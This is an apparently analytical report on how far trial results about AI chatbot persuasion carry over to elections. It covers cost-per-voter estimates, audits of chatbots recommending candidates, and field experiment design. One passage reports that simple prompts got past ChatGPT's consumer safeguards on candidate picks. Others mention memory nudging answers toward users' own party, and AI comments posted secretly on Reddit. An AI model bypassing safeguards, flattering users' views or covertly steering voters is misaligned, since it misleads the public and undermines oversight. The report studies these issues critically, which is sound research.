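*Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with government announcements of similar facts. In the surveys, the information increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. Even among people exposed to the news coverage, the effects were smaller than in the surveys, so low exposure explains only part of the gap.

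*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising by election campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Contacting voters early did have an effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Voters are hard to persuade in general elections because most already know which party they prefer, but these elections are also what people worry about most when they discuss AI and democracy.

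A recent field experiment in Texas tested a campaign with messages similar to ones that had worked in surveys. For *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization*, Gaudette, Hill and colleagues had worked with election officials in Texas and elsewhere to test messages on nearly 8,500 Americans. Scientific American reported another study, in which 10.6% of people who had read a simple explanation of how elections are kept secure believed false statements about elections, compared with 19.5% of the control group.

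Thad Kousser, who worked on those experiments with Gaudette, then led a study of a real campaign during the 2024 presidential election. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign targeted about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston whom a computer model had identified as likely to distrust elections. From late September, it sent a random half of them videos, texts, television spots, online advertisements and postcards about how officials protect the vote. The campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence in elections, and it did not lead voters to believe that non-citizens vote less often. It may have slightly increased trust in voting by mail.

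The survey covered 6,400 of these voters, about 3,200 in each group, which gives a margin of error of 2 or 3 points on a percentage. A drop of 9 points, like the one in the survey experiment, would have been obvious. Even if only a third of the voters had noticed the messages, the resulting drop of 3 points would probably have shown up. But the campaign differed from the survey experiments in several ways. It chose unusually sceptical people, used different messages and competed with everything else in a presidential election. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

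Sometimes the gap is mainly due to which trials get published. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared two sets of trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to do something. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two organizations that run nudges for American governments, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The same bias may inflate the published results of small AI persuasion trials.

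Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reached a more encouraging conclusion in 2015, when they reviewed experiments run both in a laboratory and in the field. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in one setting tended to have larger effects in the other. They warned that selective reporting and the haphazard choice of lab-field pairs could distort this figure.

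Their finding is compatible with the others, because a correlation can be high even if every effect is much smaller in the field. Together, these studies suggest that a trial is more useful for choosing between two messages than for predicting how many people either one will persuade.

### How trials can understate influence

Most of this evidence concerns messages that people didn't ask for, such as postcards and advertisements. Chatbot users start the conversation themselves, often because they haven't made up their minds. They are already paying attention and have no reason to suspect a campaign. A trial may give them a topic they don't care about and a persuader whose aim is obvious. Advice they asked for could therefore persuade them more than the same words would in a trial.

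*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) looks for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations of this kind, where the user isn't expecting any. That shows how models talk, but not whether people change their minds. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports more direct evidence from an experiment where a chatbot's answers to a neutral question about a historical event influenced people's views of it. When the researchers had the chatbot slant its answer conservative, the answer mostly moved people who already leaned that way. This suggests a limit to the argument, because people choose their own questions and may use a chatbot mainly to confirm what they think.

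Repeated use could also have a larger total effect than a trial detects. If one conversation a week moved a person by 0.5 points, and about 80% of any shift survived from one week to the next, the total would climb for a few months and level off at about 2.5 points, five times the effect of a single conversation. That survival rate leaves roughly 40% of a shift after a month, as in the 2025 experiments. If part of each shift lasts much longer, as the later follow-up suggests, the total would keep rising. It would be smaller if later conversations repeated earlier arguments.

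An assistant might become more persuasive as people come to trust it. If it has been right for months about recipes, tax forms and rashes, they may be more inclined to believe what it says about immigration. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's advantage instead shrank from one question to the next, but Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, which would erode trust. People would find it much harder to notice an occasional bias in a mostly reliable assistant.

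Finally, an effect can be too small for a trial to detect and still matter in a large population. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, hundreds of millions of people now get political information that AI systems have tailored to them. If an assistant's bias changed the votes of 0.1% of 100 million people, that would be 100,000 votes. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial without data on how participants had planned to vote would need about four million people in each group to detect that difference.

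Small effects matter more when they all point the same way. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots may largely cancel each other out, but a bias that most assistants share would not cancel out this way. Hewitt and colleagues found very similar effects across their six models, which is consistent with a shared bias. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed fairly large differences between the models.

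## Estimating real-world impact from trial results

A campaign deciding how to spend its money needs to know how many voters each dollar would persuade, which it can't work out from a trial alone. In 2025, Chen and colleagues combined two survey experiments with the prices and response rates of real advertising, and estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising.

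Redoing their short calculations with different assumptions can reverse the ranking, because the result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for chatbots.

### The effect in the surveys

The experiments ran on Prolific between December 2024 and March 2025, with 10,417 participants in total. In the first experiment, people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered the questions again. The chatbot and the teacher's video had almost identical effects both times.

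The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements. The chatbot did slightly better than the advertisement when both argued against a higher minimum wage (12.5 percentage points against 9.7). It did worse when both argued for letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as (6.0 against 9.8). On college fees, the two were about level, at 20.3 and 19.1 points. Averaged over the three issues, the two differed by 0.1 points.

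Chen and colleagues therefore treated chatbots and advertisements as equally persuasive. They based both calculations on the first experiment, where support rose by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks.

Those figures depend on an effect of 5 points, which the paper's text presents as the result for the statement about college fees alone. The appendix gives larger effects for that statement, 15.5 points falling to 6.9. Effects were smaller on two other questions, about government help and benefits for college, and the average across all three is about 12 points falling to 5. So 5 points is a fair summary of the experiment, but using 6.9 would make every cost per voter about 28% lower.

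### From points to dollars

The calculation for both methods comes down to one formula:

**Cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ (lasting effect in the trial × field ratio)**

A contact is one view of an advertisement or one conversation with a chatbot. The field ratio is the real-world effect of a message divided by its effect in a controlled trial. Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the video would probably have a smaller effect on ordinary viewers.

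To find out how much smaller, Chen and colleagues surveyed 12 academics and campaign practitioners who knew about survey experiments. They described a video that had shifted opinion by 16 points in a survey and asked what percentage of that effect would remain in a real campaign, one day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, or about 2 points, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

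The team used the lowest answer, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasiveness. At a field ratio of 1%, a lasting effect of 5 points becomes 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. Campaign practitioners estimated that YouTube ads in the 2024 election cost about $50 per 1,000 views, so 2,000 views would cost about $100.

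A chatbot can reach only people who agree to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding such people and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full 5-percentage-point effect in the field, a field ratio of 100%. At that rate, persuading one voter would take 20 conversations on average.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
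| Meta advertisements offering a conversation | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

These costs include about five cents per conversation for running the model. On Meta, a conversation counted if the user typed a single statement, whereas the median participant in the experiments typed four messages. Requiring two statements per person would raise the paid advertisements' cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

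The experiments also measured agreement with a policy, so the term "persuaded voter" overstates their results. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Changing an actual vote would therefore probably cost more than either method's estimate.

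### Using the same field ratio for both

Chen and colleagues gave advertisements a field ratio of 1% and chatbots one of 100%, which they acknowledge could overstate how well chatbots would do. They call the calculation a bounding exercise, and it works reasonably well as one because, even with assumptions that favour the chatbot this strongly, the chatbot still costs about half as much as the advertisement at best.

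It works less well as a best guess. The first row below shows the published result. The other rows, which aren't in the paper, use the same formula with different values.

| Assumptions | Advertisements | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Field ratio of 1% for advertisements and 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Field ratio of 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $525 |
| Field ratio of 1% for both | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
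| Field ratio of 14% for both, with 1.9 points left after ten months | $19 | $900 to $1,400 |

The persistence figure in the last row comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, in which about 15% of the AI's effect remained. The row also relies on the assumption that an advertisement's effect fades equally fast.

When both methods have the same field ratio, it cancels out of the comparison. Advertisements are then 48 to 74 times cheaper for the same effect, because a view costs five cents and a conversation costs at least $2.39. If the ratios differ, a chatbot is cheaper only if the share of its trial effect that it keeps is at least 48 times the share an advertisement keeps. Even if chatbots keep their full trial effect, advertisements are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once they keep more than about 2% of theirs. If advertisements keep 14%, the experts' median, a chatbot would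 have to be nearly seven times as persuasive in real life as it was in the survey to be as cost-effective.

However, using the same ratio for advertisements and chatbots probably underestimates the impact of chatbots. The price of an advertisement covers everyone who is shown it, including people who look at their phones until it ends, so its field ratio has to allow for inattention. The price of a conversation covers only people who typed something, so applying 14% to them counts some of the inattention twice. For a campaign that recruited voters through Prolific, even 100% would be a sensible assumption, because the campaign would more or less repeat the experiment.

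A field ratio of 100% is much harder to defend on Meta, since people there seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than Prolific participants. The experts answered questions only about a YouTube advertisement, so their answers can't settle the matter. A chatbot's field ratio may well be higher than an advertisement's, but the experiments provide no evidence that it is 48 times higher.

There are also good reasons to doubt the $7 figure. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. At $50 per 1,000 views and a 14% field ratio, one view each would cost $2.1 million and win over about 294,000 people. If changing opinions cost so little, the 49 campaign field experiments that Kalla and Broockman combined should have shown a clear average effect, but the average was about zero. Those experiments concern candidates in general elections, where minds are harder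 to change than on college fees, but they make the caution about the experts' median understandable.

Google's data put these YouTube advertisements at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the $50 that practitioners reported. At Google's prices, an advertisement costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with a field ratio of 1%, which is cheaper than a chatbot that keeps its full effect in the field. The published ranking therefore holds only if advertising prices are high and the field ratio is very low. Prices rise close to elections, when campaigns compete for the same viewers, so the practitioners' figure may be more realistic for October.

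### Which input matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows how much an estimate changes when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time and keeps the rest fixed. This is especially easy here because the formula only multiplies and divides, so making an input ten times larger either multiplies or divides the cost by ten.

| Input | Plausible range | Highest divided by lowest |
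|---|---|---|
| Field ratio of chatbots | 1% to 100% (a guess) | 100 |
| Field ratio of advertisements | 1% to 60% | 60 |
| Price of 1,000 advertisement views | $2.70 to $50 | 19 |
| Immediate effect of a chatbot in the trial | 6.0 to 20.3 points | 3.4 |
| Share of the effect that remains | 15% after ten months to 45% after five weeks | 3 |
| Cost per conversation | $2.39 to $3.68 | 1.5 |

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the two field ratios. A larger survey would measure the trial effect more precisely but leave these ratios, and so the real-world effect, as uncertain as before. Researchers would learn more from one field experiment that measured the effect of a chatbot already tested in a survey.

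The range for the trial effect comes from three issues, and including other subjects could widen it. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved Americans' views of presidential candidates by only 2 or 3 points out of 100, but *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports double-digit effects in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. However, a campaign would usually choose between a chatbot and an advertisement for the same subject. If an unpopular cause halves the effect of both, each gains half as many votes, but their ranking stays the same.

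Newer chatbots would reduce the advertisement's cost advantage but not eliminate it, assuming equal field ratios. On college fees, those in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues were 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement, which would reduce the advantage from 48–74 times to about 32–49 times. On these assumptions, a chatbot would need to become far more persuasive, or much cheaper to get people to use, to be more cost-effective than the advertisement.

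### Reporting the estimate

Anyone reporting such an estimate should give a range for every input and say where each range came from. Otherwise, readers can't tell from the final figure whether an input was a measured cost, a survey of 12 experts or a guess.

Combining the extreme values of the inputs gives a very wide range of estimates. If the lasting effect stays at 5 points, the price ranges above give $0.09 to $100 per persuaded voter for advertisements and $48 to $7,400 for chatbots. The nine-cent estimate is absurd, and results only from combining Google's lowest price with the most optimistic expert's estimate. Analysts often avoid this problem with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input thousands of times and reports the range that contains, say, 90% of the results. The analyst still has to decide which values are likely, and readers need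 to see those decisions because they can determine the answer.

A conditional statement is often more useful than a dollar figure. Here the statement could be that advertisements are cheaper per persuaded voter than chatbots, unless advertisements keep under about 2% of their survey effect in the real world and chatbots keep nearly all of theirs. A reader who thinks advertising barely works can then see that the conclusion might not hold.

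This information is easily lost when others report only the headline figure. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the costs from the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, but mentions neither of the field ratios behind them. Readers could reasonably conclude that the researchers had found chatbots to be cheaper, when the researchers had assumed most of the difference.

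### The limit on scale

A low cost per voter is of little use to a campaign that can reach only a few voters at that price. Prolific, the cheapest source of conversations, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them talked to the chatbot and the full effect measured in the trial carried over to their votes, the campaign would gain 5,500 votes.

Meta has a far larger audience, but few people in it wanted to talk to the chatbot. Advertisements that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, and only 55 people typed anything. Offering $1 raised the share who typed at least one statement from 0.4% to 1.2%, but many people came only for the dollar. In 59% of the paid conversations, the user never replied to the chatbot's opening question.

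Chen and colleagues projected 57,000 votes by scaling up the 73 longer conversations among 8,253 viewers to 130 million adults. They say this might be an upper bound because people respond better to a university than to other sponsors. A field ratio of 14% would reduce the projection to about 8,000 votes, and a ratio of 1% would reduce it to fewer than 600.

The Meta chatbot's intent-to-treat effect is about 0.04 points, even if each conversation keeps its full effect. A YouTube advertisement has an effect of 0.05 points per viewer at the most pessimistic expert's field ratio of 1%, and 0.7 points at 14%. Low uptake therefore reduces the chatbot's effect about as much as the 1% ratio reduces the advertisement's.

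The projection also assumes, probably wrongly, that response rates and prices stay the same from the first 8,000 people to the last of the 130 million. Meta's system may show an advertisement first to the users it predicts will respond, and later users would then be harder and more expensive to recruit.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

Low uptake is one example of how reach limits impact. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that researchers spend too much effort on how persuasive digital content is per person and too little on how many people see it. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

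Suppose a typical video persuades 1% of its 10,000 viewers, or 100 people. A version that is twice as persuasive would persuade 200. If a million people watched the original video, it would persuade 10,000. To persuade that many people with the original audience, a message would have to be 100 times as persuasive, which would mean persuading every viewer.

Evidence from campaigns supports the claim that persuasiveness varies less than audience does. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements. They found "small but meaningful variation" in how much the advertisements persuaded voters, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks. This variation is large enough that campaigns gain from testing advertisements before buying airtime, but much smaller than the differences in audience.

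The same seems to be true of language models. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best training method made models up to 51% more persuasive and the best prompt up to 27%. If the two gains multiplied, a model with both would be nearly twice as persuasive. A deployer could get a similar increase in total persuasion by doubling the share of people who start a conversation after seeing an advertisement, from 0.9% to 1.8%.

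*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour. The persuasion strategies it tested produced similar numbers of signatures, so the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the median persuasive conversation about policy in their 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, which would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Platforms may also become harder to access as they add checks on who or what is sending messages.

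### When persuasiveness matters more

The argument is about whether exposure or persuasiveness varies more between pieces of content. If two rival campaigns can afford to reach the same audience, the more persuasive message has the larger effect. The difference may be small, but it could matter in a close election.

Exposure and persuasiveness may also be harder to separate for a chatbot than for a video. A chatbot that people find interesting can keep them talking, which gives it more opportunities to persuade them. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited models to human speed and message length, conversations with the models still averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for coached debaters. The participants were paid, so the gap might differ among people who can leave whenever they like. But the result suggests that some of the skills that make a model persuasive could also increase its exposure.

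The strongest challenge comes from assistants that people already use. Chen and colleagues paid for every conversation because nobody had asked for one. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. The company that runs such an assistant would spend almost nothing to reach one more person with a political message, so its cost per persuaded voter could be close to zero even if each conversation had a tiny effect.

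When a company updates its assistant, the number of people using it stays roughly the same at first, so any sudden change in its influence would come from how the new model answers. An update like the one that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive could reach a huge audience without anyone buying advertising.

An estimate for everyday assistants would have to replace both the Meta response rate and the 5-point effect with figures from ordinary use. Most conversations with assistants aren't about politics, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, so most people will continue to see relatively little political news. Assistants also don't usually argue for a side, which makes them much less persuasive, as *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found.

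## What studies of deployed systems have found

Before the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns sent voters millions of AI-written texts, and millions of people asked a chatbot about the election. Deployers can count these contacts and researchers can record what the chatbots wrote, but neither record shows how people would have voted without the chatbot. Estimating that requires random assignment, and the clearest field experiments that used it measured payments and clicks rather than opinions.

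### Campaign texting

A partner at Vector Political told CBS News that the firm sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 campaign, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. About 1.2% of the texts therefore led to a conversation. If these conversations were as persuasive as those in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, they would have won over about 4,500 people at first, across all of the firm's clients. About 1,750 of them would still have been persuaded a month later.

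The partner also said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. Part of that time goes to other things, because people answer texts between tasks and Vector's replies are delayed while a second bot checks each one for errors. The longer conversations therefore don't necessarily mean that these people were more engaged than Hackenburg and colleagues' paid participants, who averaged nine minutes in 2025.

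Convos, which makes texting software for campaigns, worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in its second, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. It worked with a group called Defend Our Courts to support Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. They texted more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded, Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio. Convos reported about 21,000 conversations, which seems inconsistent because each conversation requires a response. The two organizations may have counted on different dates or defined a response differently. The response rate was about 0.9% by Defend Our Courts' count and 1.9% by Convos's.

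All of these figures come from organizations that sell or use AI texting, and none of them compares voters who got the texts with similar voters who didn't. Sweeney and Visnaw made that comparison for ordinary texts in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, which tested whether one text could get inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of the people who got the text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who didn't get it. A campaign that counted only the updates after its texts would have claimed an effect of 5 percentage points instead of 1.

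Convos also uses the conversation to score each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). A rising score does not necessarily mean the voter was persuaded, because a model infers the score from what the voter typed. Scores are also available only for people who kept typing.

Later contact with voters makes the effect of the texts even harder to isolate. In West Virginia, Ace Parsi's congressional campaign planned to follow its AI conversations with calls from human phone bankers. Parsi himself also called voters whom the AI had ranked as strongly opposed to him. If some of them changed their minds, his calls could have been the reason.

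### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. Most of that 8% wanted to know where candidates stood or whether something they had heard was true. Forty percent of the 8%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

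About one in five voters consult chatbots for election news and voting, according to a September survey reported in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. The two figures are hard to compare because "politics" covers much more than an election, and voters are more interested in it than adults in general. Many people also read AI-written summaries above their search results without thinking of this as using a chatbot.

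British figures are also hard to compare. Around the 2024 general election, the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote. For the 2026 elections, the consulting firm Anchor Change cites a figure of one in five UK adults. The higher figure may not reflect growth, because the later question also covered AI search services.

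Developers can analyse their own records instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which groups conversations by topic and summarizes them. The company reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use overall in 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the US election, according to a summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Anthropic later examined 250,000 conversations from October 2026 and found that 0.51%, or about 1,275, concerned elections or voting, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Only 0.002%, or about five, included requests that broke the company's rules on election integrity.

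These percentages are much smaller than the survey results, but they count conversations, not people. Someone who has 200 conversations with Claude in October and asks about the election in one of them counts as an election user in a survey, but only 0.5% of her conversations in the logs are about the election. So a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users.

Logs can also show what people ask for. In Anthropic's October sample, users mostly asked about candidates' positions on particular issues rather than whom to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reaches a similar conclusion from other Anthropic data, and also finds that people seek more political information near elections. Both analyses cover only Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Grok.

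A study's choice of records can leave out the most persuasive uses. In a 2026 pilot that let outside researchers query samples of its logs, Anthropic excluded business customers and anyone using its models through an API, which lets developers build a model into their own products. A campaign's texting agent would normally use an API, so an analysis with these exclusions could find almost no attempts to persuade voters even if campaigns were using the same model to text millions of them.

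Even complete logs would not show what people would have done without the chatbot. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes for Republicans, unless they belong to the Make America Great Again movement. OpenAI's records would contain his views, his questions and perhaps his eventual choices, but not whether he would have made the same choices if he had read a newspaper instead.

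### What chatbots told voters

In October 2026, researchers at Yale University had about 2,500 adults from 35 states with Senate races use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to get information, as they normally would. All of them already used chatbots at least once a week. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. That figure can't be applied to all voters, most of whom don't use chatbots for election information.

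The chatbots were much more likely to recommend a candidate after people had shared their views. When people asked for a recommendation without describing their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After people had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or changed anyone's vote. Many of the recommendations probably didn't change a vote. If a voter lists Democratic priorities and the chatbot recommends the Democrat, it may only have confirmed a decision she had already made. It could have more influence on her choice for a local office, where she may not recognize any of the candidates. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for these races because the local news barely covers them.

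A Princeton University audit seems to contradict the Yale result. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent a fixed set of political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers.

The results probably differ because the conversations were different. The Princeton questions typically gave ChatGPT a single priority, such as the cost of living. In the Yale study, people could explain their views over several turns, and the chatbot could ask for more detail. The two teams may also have defined a recommendation differently. A regulator who relied only on fixed questions could conclude that ChatGPT almost never recommends candidates, when it often does so for people who explain what they want.

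The Princeton audit was better suited to measuring how ChatGPT adapts its answers to the user. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so the researchers used the repeats to measure how much two answers differ when nothing has changed. They had two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rate every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without telling them whether memory had been on.

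Switching on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The answers' emphasis changed, but their sources and tone hardly did. This very small shift would reinforce people's views more than change them. The comparison is good evidence that memory affects what ChatGPT writes, but the researchers didn't test whether people who read the slanted answers became more partisan.

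Results from a deployed chatbot can go out of date within two weeks. The team repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. Before the election, it had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice, but it never did so afterwards. OpenAI may have relaxed its safeguards once the polls closed, although the researchers also changed some questions to the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), which could account for part of the change.

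Audits that query models through an API instead of the consumer product can be even more misleading. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used APIs to ask models about nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. When Convovo asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both declined to choose.

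OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see when they use ChatGPT, which is a fair criticism of the headline figures. But Parikh said that simple prompts could get past the consumer safeguards and produce mostly the same choices. He also found that, before answering, ChatGPT searched more for healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime. Such a difference could affect answers to questions about a race even when nobody asks for a recommendation.

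### Field experiments on payments and clicks

In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), the economists James Choi, Dong Huang, Zhishu Yang and Qi Zhang studied phone calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans and had a strong reason to resist persuasion. Part of their evidence came from a randomized experiment that compared AI callers with human ones by how much borrowers repaid.

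The AI callers were much less effective. Handing borrowers over to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise made to a machine may feel less binding.

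This is the opposite of the Save the Children result, where AI outperformed professional canvassers. But the borrowers had to part with their own money rather than a bonus they had just received. They were also on the phone, where the long, fast replies that seemed to help AI in typed conversations are of little use. Voice systems are improving quickly, so the measured gap may already be out of date.

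A field experiment at Meta had a more favourable result for AI. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared two models for a Facebook tool that suggests new versions of advertisers' text. One was trained to imitate good ads. The other, AdLlama, was also rewarded during training for the kind of text that had earned clicks in the past. The ten-week test covered nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad versions.

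AdLlama raised the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by 6.7%. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 3% would rise to about 3.2%. Even with so many advertisers, the p-value was 0.03, so the confidence interval must come fairly close to zero. Both groups had an AI tool, so the experiment shows that training on past clicks helped, not that AI writes better advertisements than people do.

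The training method may matter more than the size of the gain. Meta could use the behaviour of people scrolling through Facebook, who did not know they were helping to train a model, instead of simulated persuadees or paid participants. A large deployer collects this kind of feedback every day at almost no extra cost, so it could make a model more persuasive in real use without running a persuasion trial.

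Repayments and clicks don't show that anyone's beliefs changed. A borrower who pays after a call already knew that she owed the money. The call may have reminded her, worried her or made her want the calls to stop. People click on advertisements out of curiosity, by accident, or because they were already planning to buy something. An advertisement can also improve someone's opinion of a product without getting a click.

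This hardly matters to a lender, whose goal is repayment, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these experiments to predict the effect of a political chatbot. A reminder can't change a voter's opinion on immigration, and no company records when voters change their minds.

### Experiments during real elections

Some researchers have run randomized experiments during election campaigns. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot that supplied information about three ballot measures in California's November 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned people to use it and surveyed them in three waves about their political knowledge, their engagement and how much effort it took to get informed. Because the voters faced a real decision, the setting was more realistic than a survey about an invented policy. But the researchers recruited them and gave them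 the chatbot, so the study can't show how many Californians would have used it unprompted.

Macdonald (2026) describes a study that tested a chatbot on about 2,000 people shortly before the 2024 US election. The bot gives young people quick, personalized answers about political parties. Participants learned about the parties but did not become more attached to any of them. Sevi, who led the study, thinks American politics may be too polarized for young people to want to align with a party, and expects that a repeat in Canada might turn out differently.

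To learn whether AI changes the opinions of people who haven't signed up for a study, researchers have to reach them where they already discuss politics. One team tried this by secretly posting AI-written comments in Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without members' consent.

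## Designing a field experiment

A campaign that texts voters with an AI agent could measure the agent's effect by texting only a random half of its list and comparing the two halves after the election. The main obstacle is that so few people answer a campaign's texts that the average effect across the list will be tiny even if the agent is very persuasive. Researchers can work around this, but each workaround changes what the experiment measures, so they need to decide first what they want to know.

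### The question and the comparison

A campaign manager mostly wants to know whether the texts win more votes than they lose, which depends on the intent-to-treat effect. A regulator worried about what a persuasive model does to people would care more about the effect among those who engage with it. A company that runs an assistant might want to know the effect of months of ordinary use.

The research question determines what the control group should get. If the campaign leaves the control group alone, the experiment measures the effect of the whole texting operation. If volunteers text the control group, it measures what the campaign gains by switching to AI. If the control group chats with the same agent about something neutral, it measures the effect of the agent's arguments rather than of being contacted.

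The measured effect of AI texts can depend heavily on what they are compared with. Suppose AI texts raise support by 0.19 points across a list and volunteers' texts would have raised it by 0.15. The effect is then 0.19 points compared with sending no texts, and 0.04 points compared with volunteers' texts. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would probably advertise the first.

### People, households or precincts

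Randomly assigning individuals usually gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but it can bias the estimate when participants influence each other. A woman who chats with the agent may repeat its arguments to her husband. If he is in the control group and the arguments convince him, the gap between the groups shrinks and the experiment underestimates the agent's effect. The experiment overestimates the effect if the arguments irritate him and he moves the other way.

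Experimenters can assign whole groups to treatment or control when the members are likely to interact, as Nickerson (2005) advises in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*. He thinks voters on the same street rarely talk enough to affect the results, but students in the same class do. For a texting campaign, households are a sensible choice of group.

Larger groups protect better against this problem but require more people in the experiment, since members of a group resemble each other and each extra member adds less information. Randomizing households of two voters, with a correlation of 0.5 between their votes, requires 1.5 times as many people as randomizing individuals. Randomizing precincts of 1,000 voters requires about 51 times as many, even if the correlation is only 0.05.

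### Randomizing contact

In the simplest design, chance decides whom the campaign contacts. Comparing everyone assigned to contact with everyone left alone gives the intent-to-treat effect, and one division turns it into the effect on people who talked to the agent:

**Effect among those who engage = intent-to-treat effect ÷ uptake**

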